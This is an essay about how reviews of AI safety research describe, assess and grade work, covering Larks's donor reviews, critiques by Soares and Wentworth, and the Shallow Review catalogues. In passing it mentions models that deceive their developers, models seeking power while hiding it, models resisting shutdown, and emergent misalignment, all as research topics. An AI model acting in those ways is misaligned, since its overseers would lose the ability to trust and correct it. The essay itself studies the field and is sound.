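# Describing versus grading research in reviews of the AI safety field

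## What reviews of AI safety research are for

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, and of how to tell whether a given system is likely to. Some researchers train language models (the systems behind chatbots) to do what their developers and users intend, which the field calls alignment. Others try to work out what the computations inside a trained model do, or build tests for dangerous abilities such as helping an amateur make a weapon. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, define the field as technical research that makes AI more trustworthy "rather than merely more powerful". Other authors draw its scope differently. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, by the research consultancy Arb Research, counts only technical work against large unintended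 effects of future systems, which excludes deliberate misuse, a priority for Casper and Mindermann.

A field review surveys the work of a whole research field over a stated period, and it is useful because there is too much research for one person to read easily. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by title and abstract, and counted 34 safety papers in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). A different definition of safety would change both figures, though probably not by enough to hide growth this large. Someone who spent an hour on each of the 2025 safety papers would need about 32 forty-hour weeks, and would still miss work that appeared only on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers, or in the technical reports that AI companies publish about their own models.

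The people who write field reviews do not keep up either. Gavin, who signed the first catalogue in one series (2023) with only a first name, wrote that "No one has read all of this material, including us." For the 2025 catalogue in that series, Arb Research gathered more than 2,000 links, kept about 700, and warned that the result was still too long to read. Its team spent roughly two hours on each entry. Most entries cover a research agenda, meaning a line of work with shared aims or methods that spans several papers and often several organisations. The entry on sparse coding, a technique for splitting a model's internal activity into features that a person can interpret, lists 44 outputs, so two hours comes to less than three minutes per output.

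### Four things a reviewer can do with a paper

Reviewers mix four tasks that are worth separating: describing a piece of work, assessing whether its results hold, ranking it against other work, and recommending where money or careers should go. To see the differences, suppose a university team publishes a lie detector for chatbots, a small classifier trained on the internal activity of one freely downloadable model. The classifier distinguished honest answers from lies 94% of the time on 2,000 test questions.

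A reviewer who describes the paper reports the method, the model, the test and the 94%. She is claiming only that the team reported these things, not that the detector works. This takes little more than careful reading, and the team can write in to correct her mistakes. For example, a commenter from one of the groups in the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* complained that the links to the group's three listed outputs were right but the titles appeared to be made up.

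To assess the paper, she has to check whether the 94% accuracy reflects an ability to detect lying. Suppose she downloads the team's code and tries the detector on a new kind of question, where the model lies while playing a character. Accuracy drops to 58%, when guessing would get 50%. She concludes that the classifier has learned something about the original questions and not much about lying. This is still a claim about the world, and another laboratory could repeat her test and show that she made a mistake. But the test took her a week, and a reviewer with two hours per agenda cannot do it.

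Ranking a paper means comparing it with others. She ranks the lie detector paper seventh of the year's nine on the subject. That requires a common standard, and people can disagree about which one to use. A colleague who cares more about running costs than about performance on unfamiliar questions might agree with her on every fact and still rank the paper third.

A recommendation depends on facts that aren't in any of the nine papers. A donor wants to know what an extra $50,000 would achieve. The top-ranked paper may come from a rich company that will do the follow-up anyway. The team ranked seventh may have run out of money but understand what went wrong, and could repeat the experiment on five models by spring. The reviewer could sensibly recommend funding that team instead. Career advice also depends on facts outside the papers, such as the reader's skills.

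Real reviews mix description, assessment and ranking, sometimes within a couple of lines. Emergent misalignment is the finding that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general. Arb Research defines the term in its catalogue and then adds that the agenda quickly led to "a stream of exciting work". The definition is description, but "exciting" is an assessment, or perhaps a ranking, and Arb gives no reasons for it.

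### Three kinds of review

Field reviews come in three main kinds. A graded review rates work or organisations as better or worse, often to guide donations, as the pseudonymous writer Larks did for some years. A descriptive catalogue lists and summarises work without ranking it. The Shallow Reviews are catalogues of this kind and recur as an example below. A consensus assessment is a report by many experts, usually at the request of governments, on what the evidence supports. The *International AI Safety Report*, now in its second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), is the best example and began with a mandate from world leaders at a 2023 summit.

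| Kind of review | Usual author | Intended reader | What the authors undertake to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded review | One person, or a few | Donors and grantmakers | Little by rule; some graders set aside private information and activities other than research |
| Descriptive catalogue | A small team | Researchers, newcomers, anyone trying to look something up | Scores and rankings; usually policy work and anything not public |
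| Consensus assessment | Dozens of experts, sometimes more than a hundred | Policymakers | Specific policy recommendations |

Who writes a review affects everything else about it, because no one is responsible for a consensus text in quite the same way that a lone grader is responsible for every sentence. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a 40-member body that the United Nations General Assembly set up in 2025, says in a disclaimer to its *Preliminary Report* that the text represents a broad consensus and that members need not endorse every point. Bengio and colleagues also warn that their text does not necessarily represent the views of any one contributor, including the chair, although the chair has ultimate responsibility for it. Readers who want to know exactly who thinks an approach has failed will therefore find it easier to ask a grader than a panel.

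### Two meanings of "neutral"

People call both catalogues and consensus assessments neutral, but the word can mean two things. It can mean that the author makes no recommendations, and describes how things stand without saying what anyone should do. It can also mean that the author makes no judgements, and reports what researchers did and claimed without saying whether it works. A review can be neutral in one sense and not the other.

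The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can judge research without breaking its promise to make no recommendations. Its mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", and its members explain that a "balanced" analysis means evaluating data without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism. They also write that reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking. This is a severe judgment on a whole branch of safety research, but it fits the mandate because it does not tell any government what to do. Under a similar rule, Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations but do say that reliable safety testing before a model's release has become harder.

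Gavin did nearly the reverse, suggesting places to donate without grading anyone. Most entries in the 2023 catalogue have a line for five criteria from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent and pessimistic writer on AI risk, including operational security and commitment to the common good. Gavin left these unscored and wrote in the introduction that the catalogue, unlike Larks's reviews, was not primarily meant to direct donations. The same introduction still suggests four places to donate, on the grounds that some good work is short of money.

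Casper and Mindermann are a more awkward case because they in effect recommend topics without grading anyone's work on them. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries commented on drafts, in writing and at a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, and the writers revised the text over several rounds to bring out points of broad agreement. They describe the result as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document", but it consists largely of research priorities, and they hope it will inform research funding.

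Probably nobody can avoid judgement entirely. Somebody at Arb Research decided which 1,300 or so links to drop, and Gavin concedes that even a list of links is "plenty subjective". Still, how to read what reviewers leave unsaid depends on what they promised to avoid. If they promised only to avoid recommendations, they can still write that an approach has failed, and a reader can fairly ask why they did not. If they promised to avoid judgements, a reader can infer nothing from their silence, and they may describe a failed approach in the same tone as a thriving one.

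### The argument over grading

Funders and supervisors already grade research when they choose between applicants or steer students away from projects, but they share many of their reasons only in conversation. A donor in another city, or a graduate student in a department with no safety group, doesn't hear these reasons. Published grades let these people know what insiders think, even if they then disagree. Publishing grades also saves work, since otherwise every newcomer has to find out separately that, for example, a lie detector fails when the model is playing a character.

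Graders may be wrong, and their mistakes affect other people. Anyone who covers hundreds of papers will grade many outside their specialism. A grader who believes that safety depends on mathematical theory will mark down experiments, and the low marks will look like findings about the experiments when they mostly reflect the grader's belief. Early work also gets low grades because it has few results to show. If a small group loses its funding because of a low grade, the work stops and nobody learns whether the grade was right.

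Description avoids most of this. Researchers are more willing to correct an entry about their work than to help someone grade it. Readers with different aims can use the same list, and governments that disagree on AI policy can support a common account of the evidence. But readers may not learn which approaches are known to have failed. Arb Research partly remedies this by pointing readers to standing critiques and keeping a "graveyard" of agendas it knows to be inactive. The graveyard doesn't show which agendas failed, though, because a promising project can stop when its leader changes jobs, and people can work for years on an approach that doesn't work.

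Much of the disagreement comes down to two factual questions. The first is whether grades are reliable, meaning that experts who judge the same work separately reach similar grades and that later events bear those grades out. The second is how well readers can judge the work themselves. A donor who can tell from a description alone that 94% on one model and one set of questions is a fragile result does not need a grade, but a donor without technical training probably cannot tell. The reviewer also has a middle option that is easy to overlook, which is to publish her 58% without a grade. Readers would learn about the failure, and she would not have to defend a grading standard or tell anyone where to send money.

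### Conflict of interest, recusal and softening

A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or personal tie that could bias a reviewer's judgement. The reviewer of the lie detector would have one if her employer sold a rival detector, if she had supervised the lead author's doctorate, or if they shared a house. Such a tie is a reason to be careful, but it doesn't prove that the reviewer is biased.

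Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, paid for the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, and Gavin names the same grantmaker as the funder of several agendas in the 2023 catalogue. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, also co-chairs the United Nations panel and sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus.

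A reviewer with a conflict of interest can disclose it and still judge the work, leaving readers to discount the judgement as they see fit. A stricter response is recusal, in which the reviewer withdraws from judging that work. Recusal removes the possible bias, but the review also loses the reviewer's knowledge. For example, the person who best understands why a lie detector fails may well have helped to build it.

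Softening occurs when a review states a negative judgement more weakly than the reviewers hold it, or omits it. Suppose three reviewers all believe that the detector does not work outside its original questions, and one of them writes so in a draft. A colleague who will need the detector team's cooperation next year proposes "generalises poorly" instead. After another round of comments, the published sentence is "further work could explore generalisation". That sentence is true, but no reader will learn from it that three experts think the method has failed.

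Reviewers can make their wording milder because they have changed their minds, which is different from softening it. If the team had sent in new results with 85% accuracy on the role-playing questions, the reviewers would have changed their minds and revised the text accordingly. Someone who has only the published version cannot tell which happened, so evidence of softening has to come from other sources, such as earlier drafts, reviewers' comments, or what the reviewers say in private.

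## Reviews that rate work and recommend funding

Larks graded AI safety organisations every year from 2016 to 2021 to help donors decide where to give. He compared his role to that of GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, and to an analyst who studies companies for investors. He did the reviews around paid work, and relied on published documents and a few questions he emailed to each organisation. His last review covers research published between December 2020 and November 2021.

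### How Larks compared organisations

He went through the organisations one at a time and wrote a short paragraph on most of the papers he had read, explaining the idea and often giving his opinion of it. He gave no numerical scores, but wrote of the papers he liked best, "Overall I thought this was an excellent paper."

That sentence was about work by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda on a program that learns by imitating a teacher. The program keeps several models of how the teacher behaves, and gives each possible action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns to it. Suppose one model puts 90% on turning left and 10% on turning right, and another reverses those numbers. Each action then gets 10%, and in the remaining 80% of cases the program asks the teacher what to do. They proved results suggesting that this keeps catastrophes unlikely. Larks was not sure about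 their assumption that the program's initial set of models includes a correct model of the teacher.

Larks's criticism was usually short. He called a report by the United Nations secretary-general "largely a list of pieties" and a paper on AI governance "heavy on buzz words". Sometimes he also gave an argument. When Andrew Critch, a safety researcher, sketched futures in which companies run by AI systems compete so hard that humanity dies out, Larks objected that textbook economics suggests the opposite, because fierce competition is good for customers, and a firm with no profit to spare can't afford to fortify itself or antagonise a rich and powerful public. Readers can weigh that argument without knowing anything about Larks, whereas they have to trust his judgment to accept a remark like "heavy on buzz words".

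Larks generally did not check the proofs in the papers, and he trusted researchers to report their simulations honestly. He also admitted that, as a non-expert, he found essays easier to judge than technical papers, though he thought the technical papers much more valuable. His praise is therefore mostly about ideas. A donor can learn from it that a project would be worth having if it worked, but less about whether it does. The published verdicts are probably also more favorable than his opinions, because he chose not to discuss most weak work.

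Larks then compared each organisation's output with its budget. In principle this gives a rough measure of cost-effectiveness, but he did the weighing in his head and published no ratio. A simple count would have been misleading, because someone still has to judge how much each piece is worth. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group known for mathematical work, spent about $7.5 million in 2021, and Larks discussed four of its public pieces, or roughly $1.9 million each. The much smaller Global Catastrophic Risk Institute spent $415,000 and had six, or about $69,000 each. But one of those six was a statement condemning the attack on the US Capitol, while one of MIRI's four was a new mathematical treatment of causality that Larks called excellent. MIRI also kept most of its work private, so a count of public pieces would leave that work out.

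### Reserves as a measure of urgency

Larks then asked how badly each organisation needed money soon. His formula was:

reserves (in years) = (cash and grants) / (next year's budget)

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which had just separated from Oxford University, had about $3.5 million in cash and expected it to last two to three years, or less if it grew faster. Larks did not print its budget, but dividing the cash by the years it was expected to last implies spending of $1.2 million to $1.75 million a year. He was sceptical of charities that said they needed donations because they wanted much more than 18 months of spending in the bank. At GovAI's implied rates, 18 months of spending would be $1.75 million to $2.6 million, so it already held $0.9 million to $1.75 million more than Larks thought a charity could easily justify. GovAI seems to have taken a similar view, since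 it was not actively asking for donations.

Larks chose 18 months because many donors give in December. A charity that starts that season with a year's money adds whatever it raises, which leaves a margin before the next round. Larks thought that money beyond 18 months' worth could do more good elsewhere, and that a charity with very large reserves no longer has to convince donors that it is useful.

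| Organisation | Cash and pledged funding | Planned spending, 2022 | Reserves in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | $11 million | $1.75 million | about 6 |
| MIRI | $30 million | $6 million | about 5 |
| GovAI | $3.5 million | $1.2–1.75 million (implied) | 2 to 3 (its own estimate) |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | $600,000 | $350,000 | 1.7 |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $2.4 million | $2 million | 1.2 |
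| AI Safety Support | $440,000 | $650,000 | 0.7 |

Larks warned that these figures were only suggestive. A low number could mean that donors had neglected a good organisation, or that they had looked at it closely and decided not to fund it. The formula also requires financial accounts. The Future of Humanity Institute, whose research had often impressed Larks, could not provide any because Oxford University had temporarily banned it from fundraising.

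### The hidden choice

Larks ended by saying where he would give his own money, but he wanted readers to reach their own conclusions first. He therefore wrote the passage in rot13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one thirteen places further along the alphabet. Anyone can decode it in seconds with a free website, but readers would not see his choice by accident.

In the decoded passage, he said he was giving to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individual researchers and small projects, and that the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative would probably have come second. He declined to call this a recommendation because he had so many conflicts of interest. He also explained that many of the organisations doing the best research were poor places to donate that year, because they were companies, already had enough money for their plans, or disclosed too little for him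 to evaluate them.

As evidence for the Long-Term Future Fund, Larks estimated that 85% of the roughly $5 million it granted in 2021 went to things he would have funded himself. This figure measures how far the fund's managers agreed with him, and a donor can learn little from it about what the grants achieved. He had also asked the organisations he contacted which other organisation they would most like to see funded, and the fund won easily. Larks recognised that this question favours well-known and socially central organisations, and that some respondents might hope for a grant from the fund, though he thought most of them were sincere.

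The fund's public record was poor. The total on its website was out of date by about eight months, 55 grants and $3.5 million. Larks still donated, partly because the managers had shown him enough in private. This may well have been the right decision, but his readers could not check what he had seen.

Larks looked up the fellows chosen in 2018 and 2019 for a doctoral fellowship run by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and scanned the abstracts of what they had published since. More than half had no publications relevant to AI safety, and only two had contributed to a paper he considered highly relevant. The funder apparently never meant the fellowship to be specific to safety, so the result doesn't show that it failed to do what the funder intended. But anyone could repeat his check, and few graders follow up on earlier grants in this way.

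### Why the reviews stopped

Larks (2022) announced in *Larks's Quick takes* in August 2022 that he would not write another review, and he offered the job to anyone who wanted it. The work took a lot of time, he had many conflicts of interest by then, and he no longer needed the reviews to stay involved in the field.

Larks's most interesting reason was that small donors had less use for the reviews. If a small donor gives to a large organisation that the big funders already support, those funders will probably give that much less, so the donation changes almost nothing. If the big funders have turned the organisation down, the donor is quite likely wrong to like it. If the organisation is too small for the big funders to have heard of, Larks probably could not help either. This argument depends on the big funders' judgement and survival. One of the two funders he named was FTX, a cryptocurrency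 exchange whose founders were giving heavily to the field, and it collapsed less than three months later.

Nuño Sempere, who had evaluated some of the Long-Term Future Fund's earlier grants, suggested that Larks hire a research assistant, a role Larks had advertised in his last review. Sempere agreed that small donors were no longer the main audience, but thought the reviews could still be valuable if big funders read them and changed their minds, and noted that there were few other thorough investigations of the whole field. Ozzie Gooen, a former part-time manager at the fund, thought the reviews might now be more useful than ever because people were making more decisions, although Larks's time had also become more valuable.

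Larks later described the reviews as a huge amount of "somewhat painful" work, and said it was never clear how many people they helped. They got plenty of upvotes, but so did posts that took much less effort. Some donors told him, occasionally years afterwards, that they had used a review, but generally didn't say how much difference it had made. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, once mentioned the reviews, but Larks heard about this long afterwards and knew of nothing Suleyman had done as a result. Someone at Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, missed the reviews enough to offer to pay for new ones covering 2022 and 2023. Neither Larks nor anyone else seems to know whether six years of reviews led people to donate to better places.

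### Soares on plans that miss the problem

Other writers have judged whole research agendas, rather than papers and organisations as Larks did. The best-known attempt is *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022) by Nate Soares, who led MIRI. Soares expects that an AI system's abilities will at some point spread quickly to many new kinds of task, while the training that made it behave well will not carry over. He calls this the "sharp left turn". For each of about fifteen approaches, he asked whether success would help with this problem.

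Soares thought most of the approaches did not address the main problem. He counted about three that addressed part of it, all supported by MIRI, his own institute, and one or two more that might help if they succeeded far beyond his expectations. Another two or so could make things slightly safer if somebody else solved the main problem. The remaining nine or more depended on the problem not arising or on finding a way around it. Soares acknowledged that MIRI funded, or had offered to fund, nearly everyone whose work he considered both relevant and new.

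Soares's review of Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK) shows how he reached these verdicts. The Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group that Paul Christiano founded, wanted to train a second model to report what a first model had learned about the world, so that developers could catch deception early and train it away. Soares objected that a model might gain its most important abilities outside training, much as people gain abilities from books and not only from their genes, and that further training might then not correct it quickly enough. The first model might also develop concepts that the reporting model could not translate. If the reporting model became capable enough to translate them, developers would need a way to keep it honest too. He concluded that the plan was "mostly just assuming its way out from under the hard problem".

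In a long reply, Christiano argued that Soares was relying on a rough intuition about where the difficulty lies, which neither experiments nor formal reasoning had yet tested much. He listed four ways a system might gain abilities outside ordinary training, such as searching internally for good strategies or working out better ways to think. He considered some of these real problems but saw none that made the approach unworkable, and he asked Soares for a concrete case in which it would fail.

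This is a better exchange than most published criticism of research gets, because Soares named the plan and said exactly why he thought it wouldn't work. Christiano could therefore answer each step, which he couldn't have done if Soares had only written that more research on ELK was needed.

But Soares misdescribed some of the work before he graded it. He wrote most of the piece as conversations with imaginary versions of the researchers, and warned that he was probably misunderstanding them. He had shown a few of the dialogues to the people concerned. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, who saw the section on their work, asked him to quote them instead of paraphrasing, and the delay that followed convinced him that doing the same for everyone would take too long. After publication, the alignment appendix's main author for a paper on truthful AI said that training a system to be truthful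 had never been meant as a complete plan for alignment. Someone working on ELK said that Soares had got its aims wrong too. Another reader said that critics should quote researchers' published work, because otherwise nobody can tell whether they are arguing with the researchers or with a stereotype.

Waiting for more evidence may not settle the matter either. Soares does not expect much more of it before the sharp left turn arrives, so the good behaviour of present systems would hardly count against his view. Richard Ngo, one of the researchers whom Soares had imagined, put the chance that Soares was right about the problem at perhaps 20%. Anyone who finds the sharp left turn unlikely has little reason to accept the low grades, and for now little could change either side's mind.

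### Wentworth's verdict on the whole field

Two years later John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher whose own agenda Soares had rated among the better ones, extended this kind of judgement to nearly everybody in the field. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) compares most safety researchers to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. He argues that they work on easy problems rather than the ones likely to decide whether humanity survives. He did not try to prove this. For the case against particular agendas he referred readers to his own earlier posts and to Soares, so anyone who had rejected those arguments had little reason to accept his conclusion.

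Wentworth also explains why researchers end up on problems that yield visible results, using two imaginary newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on ELK, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another subject. Bob spends the same months on debate, a scheme in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge, and gets small but tangible results. Funders can see Bob's results, so he stays in the field. After this has happened many times, most of the remaining researchers are people like Bob, whether or not their work matters. Wentworth thinks that people also shy away from hard problems when they see no way to begin, and that the field has recruited too many ordinary science undergraduates through student clubs. He would prefer people with roughly the technical ability of someone with a physics PhD.

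The selection story is plausible, and it could be true even if Wentworth is wrong about which problems matter. The claim about recruitment is easier to check. A commenter replied to Wentworth with figures from MATS, a large training programme for new safety researchers. According to the commenter, only about 20% of participants in the last four or so rounds had been undergraduates, personal recommendations brought in the most applicants, and student groups ranked below several other sources. These figures cover only one programme, but Wentworth offered only his impression on this point.

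Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, accepted that a lot of alignment work focuses on what is easy to study rather than what matters, but thought it a mistake to condemn the whole field for that. He pointed out that many language and vision specialists once dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matching that made no progress towards real intelligence, and that some of the most important papers attracted little notice at first. Safety work that looks superficial today might also turn out to be important. Wentworth replied that he could accept most work being bad, as it is in any field, but that in alignment the bad work was also the most popular.

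Gao then brought up interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models, and Wentworth conceded that his criticism didn't include it. He said it would plausibly be on track to deal with the central problems if the world had ten times as long as it seems to have. He gave this opinion only because Gao disagreed and kept asking. It is much milder than what a reader would take from the postmortem, and it covers one of the largest areas of safety research.

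Wentworth had held up a theory conference called ILIAD as an example of the right kind of work, but one of its organisers, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, answered with a parody of him in which a physicist called John finds it easier to dismiss other people's research than to read it. Other commenters thought that Wentworth had the history backwards, and that the field's mistake had been to spend too long on abstract theory before trying things on actual models. When readers later reviewed the post, one gave it minus four points and called it "anti-helpful on net", while another gave it plus four and found much of it insightful.

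### When one person's taste sets the grade

Even a carefully reasoned verdict may mostly reflect how the reviewer expects AI to develop. Soares and Wentworth mark down experiments on current models because they expect future systems to differ in important ways. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay in the same genre, dismisses Christiano's later theoretical work as "trying to solve alignment via galaxy-brained math proofs", arguing that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, not theory. None of these grades depends on finding an error in a paper. A reviewer who changed their mind about how AI will develop would have to change most of the grades, even without reading anything new about the projects.

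One partial remedy is to state the assumption next to the opinion. Thomas and Eli (2022) did this for some of the roughly two dozen groups and approaches in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, a review that took about 75 hours. They signed their opinions separately and often attached probabilities. For example, Eli was "very excited" by a project to test how close language models are to being able to seize power, while Thomas thought it about 70% likely that AI abilities would jump too quickly for this kind of test to help. A reader who puts that chance at 20% can see that she should value the project more highly than Thomas does.

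Thomas and Eli printed only Thomas's opinion of ELK, which was very different from the one Soares had published earlier that year. Thomas called ELK "one of the most promising angles of attack" but doubted whether a solution exists even in theory. A donor who had read only one of these reviews would have come away either keen to fund ELK or convinced that it missed the point, with no way of knowing how much that depended on which review they had read.

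### Who grades for donors now

Nobody seems to have fully taken over Larks's practice of writing a paragraph on each paper and checking each organization's bank balance. For ordinary donors, the closest substitute is probably the guides to nonprofits by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes regularly about AI and has been an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund gives away money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a software entrepreneur. It combines the views of many evaluators when it allocates grants, so it relies less on one reviewer's taste. In two rounds in 2021 it gave away about $19.4 million. Larks estimated that 75% went to things he would have funded, a lower share than for the Long-Term Future Fund.

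Individual donors also publish their reasoning, sometimes with evaluations of the organisations they considered. One donor's guide from November 2024 covers groups that work on AI policy. The donor claimed no expertise in AI, did not know which technical approaches were most promising, and noted that experts disagreed about this too. The donor therefore compared technical research as a whole with policy work, using a rough model of how likely an extra donation was to turn failure into success.

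Policy work came out about three times as cost-effective as technical research with the writer's own numbers, and more than 1,000 times with somewhat more pessimistic ones. Technical research came out ahead if the chance of solving alignment without government action was close to even. The writer called the inputs "made-up" and acknowledged deciding to favour policy before building the model. Because the assumptions are stated, a donor who disagrees can change them and get a different answer. The donor still has to estimate how likely researchers are to solve alignment without government action, a figure no guide can supply.

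## Catalogues that describe without scoring

Gavin started the Shallow Reviews in 2023 because he thought most maps of the AI safety field were too old to be useful and nobody had a shared picture of what everyone was doing, which work people had abandoned, and why. He included any agenda he had heard of that at least one person had recently been working on, whether or not he thought the work was good. The second edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, was by technicalities, Stag and colleagues. Arb Research published the third in 2025.

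### One entry, line by line

The 2023 entry on Superalignment is a good example of the format. Superalignment was OpenAI's project to prepare for an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person. Gavin's one-sentence summary is "be ready to align a human-level automated alignment researcher."

Gavin next describes the theory of change, which is how the work is supposed to make AI safer. The automated researcher would help with scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they can't easily check), which would help stop models from learning goals their developers never intended. Gavin reports this plan without saying how likely it is to work.

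He then names four people, including Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and estimates the staff at "30?" full-time equivalents. Under outputs for the year, he lists no papers and refers the reader to the whole organisation. Under critiques, he gives seven links labelled with little more than a name, including Christiano, MIRI, Wentworth and Gao, and adds "lol" after Gao's. He lists Microsoft as the funder. He estimates the project's resources at roughly $100 million in computing power alone, or 20% of what OpenAI had secured.

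A reader can get through all this in a minute and learn whom to write to, how big the project is and where to find objections. She still won't know whether the seven critics found the same flaw or different ones, or whether OpenAI had answered any of them. To find out, she has to read all seven and then decide who is right.

### Five questions that Gavin left blank

The line for Yudkowsky's five criteria, which he devised for organisations that might build very powerful AI, comes between the funder and the resources. Trustworthy command means that the people in charge would use such a system responsibly. Closure is the organisation's ability to keep dangerous findings to itself, and operational security is its ability to stop outsiders from stealing them. Commitment to the common good concerns whom the project is meant to benefit. Alignment mindset is roughly a habit of looking for ways one's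 own safety plan could fail.

Gavin put a single question mark against all five in every entry that has the line. He called this "Chekhov's evaluation", presumably after the playwright's rule that a gun on the wall in the first act has to go off later, but the catalogue never gives the evaluation. He said he wasn't trying to insult anyone and wanted to remind readers that "we often know little about each other."

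This is a fair reason for most entries. Someone working from public documents cannot tell whether a company's staff would leak a dangerous result. But Gavin had worked with a few of the groups and must have known more about those, yet he gave them all the same question mark. A reader can't tell whether he had no idea or had an opinion and kept it to himself.

Gavin's choice of Yudkowsky's questions as criteria also suggests what a good organisation looks like, even without scores. A university group that publishes everything would do badly on closure, for example, though many academics would count that openness in its favour.

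### Sorting as a form of judgement

The 2025 entries do not have this line. Arb Research added other labels, which describe the research more than the people doing it. One label, the "target case", comes from a scheme by Richard Ngo and shows how difficult an agenda's supporters seem to expect alignment to be. An optimistic-case agenda helps if, for instance, models' written reasoning accurately reflects how they reach their answers. A worst-case agenda is meant to help even if models are seeking power and hiding it from the start. The team gives the worst-case label to AI control, which tries to get useful work out of models that may be plotting against their developers.

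Such labels partly solve the problem with Soares's and Wentworth's verdicts, which depend on how each of them expects AI to develop. A reader who thinks alignment will probably be fairly easy can see from the label that control is aimed at a situation she considers unlikely. She doesn't need to know what the cataloguers expect, but she does have to trust that they labelled the agenda correctly.

Another label gives Arb Research's best guess about which alignment problems an agenda would affect if it succeeded, using a list of problems by David Dalrymple (davidad). Soares asked much the same question about the sharp left turn alone, while Arb Research covers several problems and draws no conclusion.

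Readers can still draw their own conclusions from a catalogue that doesn't score research. The website version of the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists 24 agendas under the problem that human values are hard to specify, and only six under the problem that an AI system pursuing a goal has reasons to resist being shut down or modified. A donor would be hasty to infer from these counts that the second problem is neglected, because an agenda with two researchers counts as much as one with five hundred.

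The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* makes some much more direct judgements. Its table of five large AI companies includes each one's average safety score, taken from three outside raters. The averages range from 17% to 51%. The team prints grades only when someone else has awarded them. Its section on China says that the country's AI companies "often don't attempt to be safe", which is about as harsh as anything Larks wrote.

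Judgement can also be hidden in a description. In 2023 Gavin listed the assumptions behind what the catalogue now calls iterative alignment, the standard practice of adjusting a model until its outputs look right. Two of them were that a model cannot deceive its developers without practice and that alignment is a superficial feature. He labelled the assumptions "imputed" and said he had not seen any of the companies involved state the resulting theory. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* gives much the same list as the agenda's general theory of change, in quotation marks and without that warning. A newcomer could easily take this for the companies' own account, when it is closer to a critic's account of what they would have to believe.

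### The editorial

Gavin put his own opinions in an editorial, which appeared at the front of the catalogue in 2023. He told most readers to read only the editorial and skim the section on their own area of work, so he expected most people to see his judgements. He thought, with low confidence, that research on the inner workings of models probably had enough people by then. This was career advice, though the catalogue was not supposed to grade anyone. He also praised the training programme MATS as working well on average but with high variance, and noted that it was still short of money.

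The editorial goes further than the entry on Superalignment. Gavin wrote that the big companies seemed to be "betting the farm" on scalable oversight, and that the bet would fail if AI abilities jumped suddenly or if models learned the wrong lesson in a way nobody could undo. Soares made similar objections to ELK. The entry itself does not include Gavin's objections, though they may appear behind one of its seven links.

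By 2025 the editorial had grown to about 6,000 words, and Gavin published it separately under his own name, with a warning that it consisted of subjective impressions. The catalogue links to it. Publishing it separately keeps the rest of the team from appearing to endorse one member's opinions. But Arb Research expects people to use the catalogue mainly for looking things up, and someone who searches for one agenda may never open the editorial.

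For iterative alignment, the entry in the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* gives a definition, an estimate of more than 500 staff, the assumptions quoted above and eight critiques. Someone who read only the entry would miss much of what Gavin says in the essay. There he calls this approach the world's de facto strategy, describes it as a stack of techniques that "everyone admits are individually weak", and explains why it is so hard to tell whether the stack is strong enough. Several weak layers can protect well if they fail at different times, but not if the same trick gets past all of them. The companies do not say which layers they use, so outside researchers test methods one at a time and can't find out which ones fail together.

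This argument is useful and doesn't depend on Gavin's taste. A company could answer it by publishing its list of layers. The argument would fit in the entry in two sentences.

The essay also explains what is "exciting" about emergent misalignment, which gives readers an argument they can dispute more easily than the word alone. Gavin considers the underlying result the great safety discovery of the year. He admits that it exposes another serious weakness in current training methods, but thinks it is good news overall because, if models connect one kind of bad behaviour with others, developers may be able to use the same connection to push a model towards good behaviour in general.

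### What happened to the abandoned work

Part of Gavin's original complaint was that people had dropped work without anyone else learning why. Arb Research says it tracks things that "didn't pan out", but the 2025 catalogue does very little of this. Its graveyard lists two items without explanation: half of Meta's research laboratory FAIR, and an effort to make the testing of AI models more scientific. A separate list has three agendas whose organisations were still active but had published no technical safety work that year.

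The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* does not list Superalignment in its graveyard, although the project had ended. Its only mention of the project is a remark in OpenAI's entry that it has "no named successor", next to a line giving the company's public alignment agenda as "None". A reader who remembers the $100 million of computing power from 2023 won't learn from the entry what became of it or whether the idea failed.

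A better example is the 2023 edition's entry on a small group that set out to study Soares's sharp left turn and drifted into more general theory. Gavin lists three members as having worked on the project in the past, a $269,200 grant to one of them, and one output for the year, a postmortem. Anyone considering the same work could see that others had tried it and read their account of how it went. Gavin could convey this with one word and a link only because the researchers had written the postmortem, which few people do when a project fades out.

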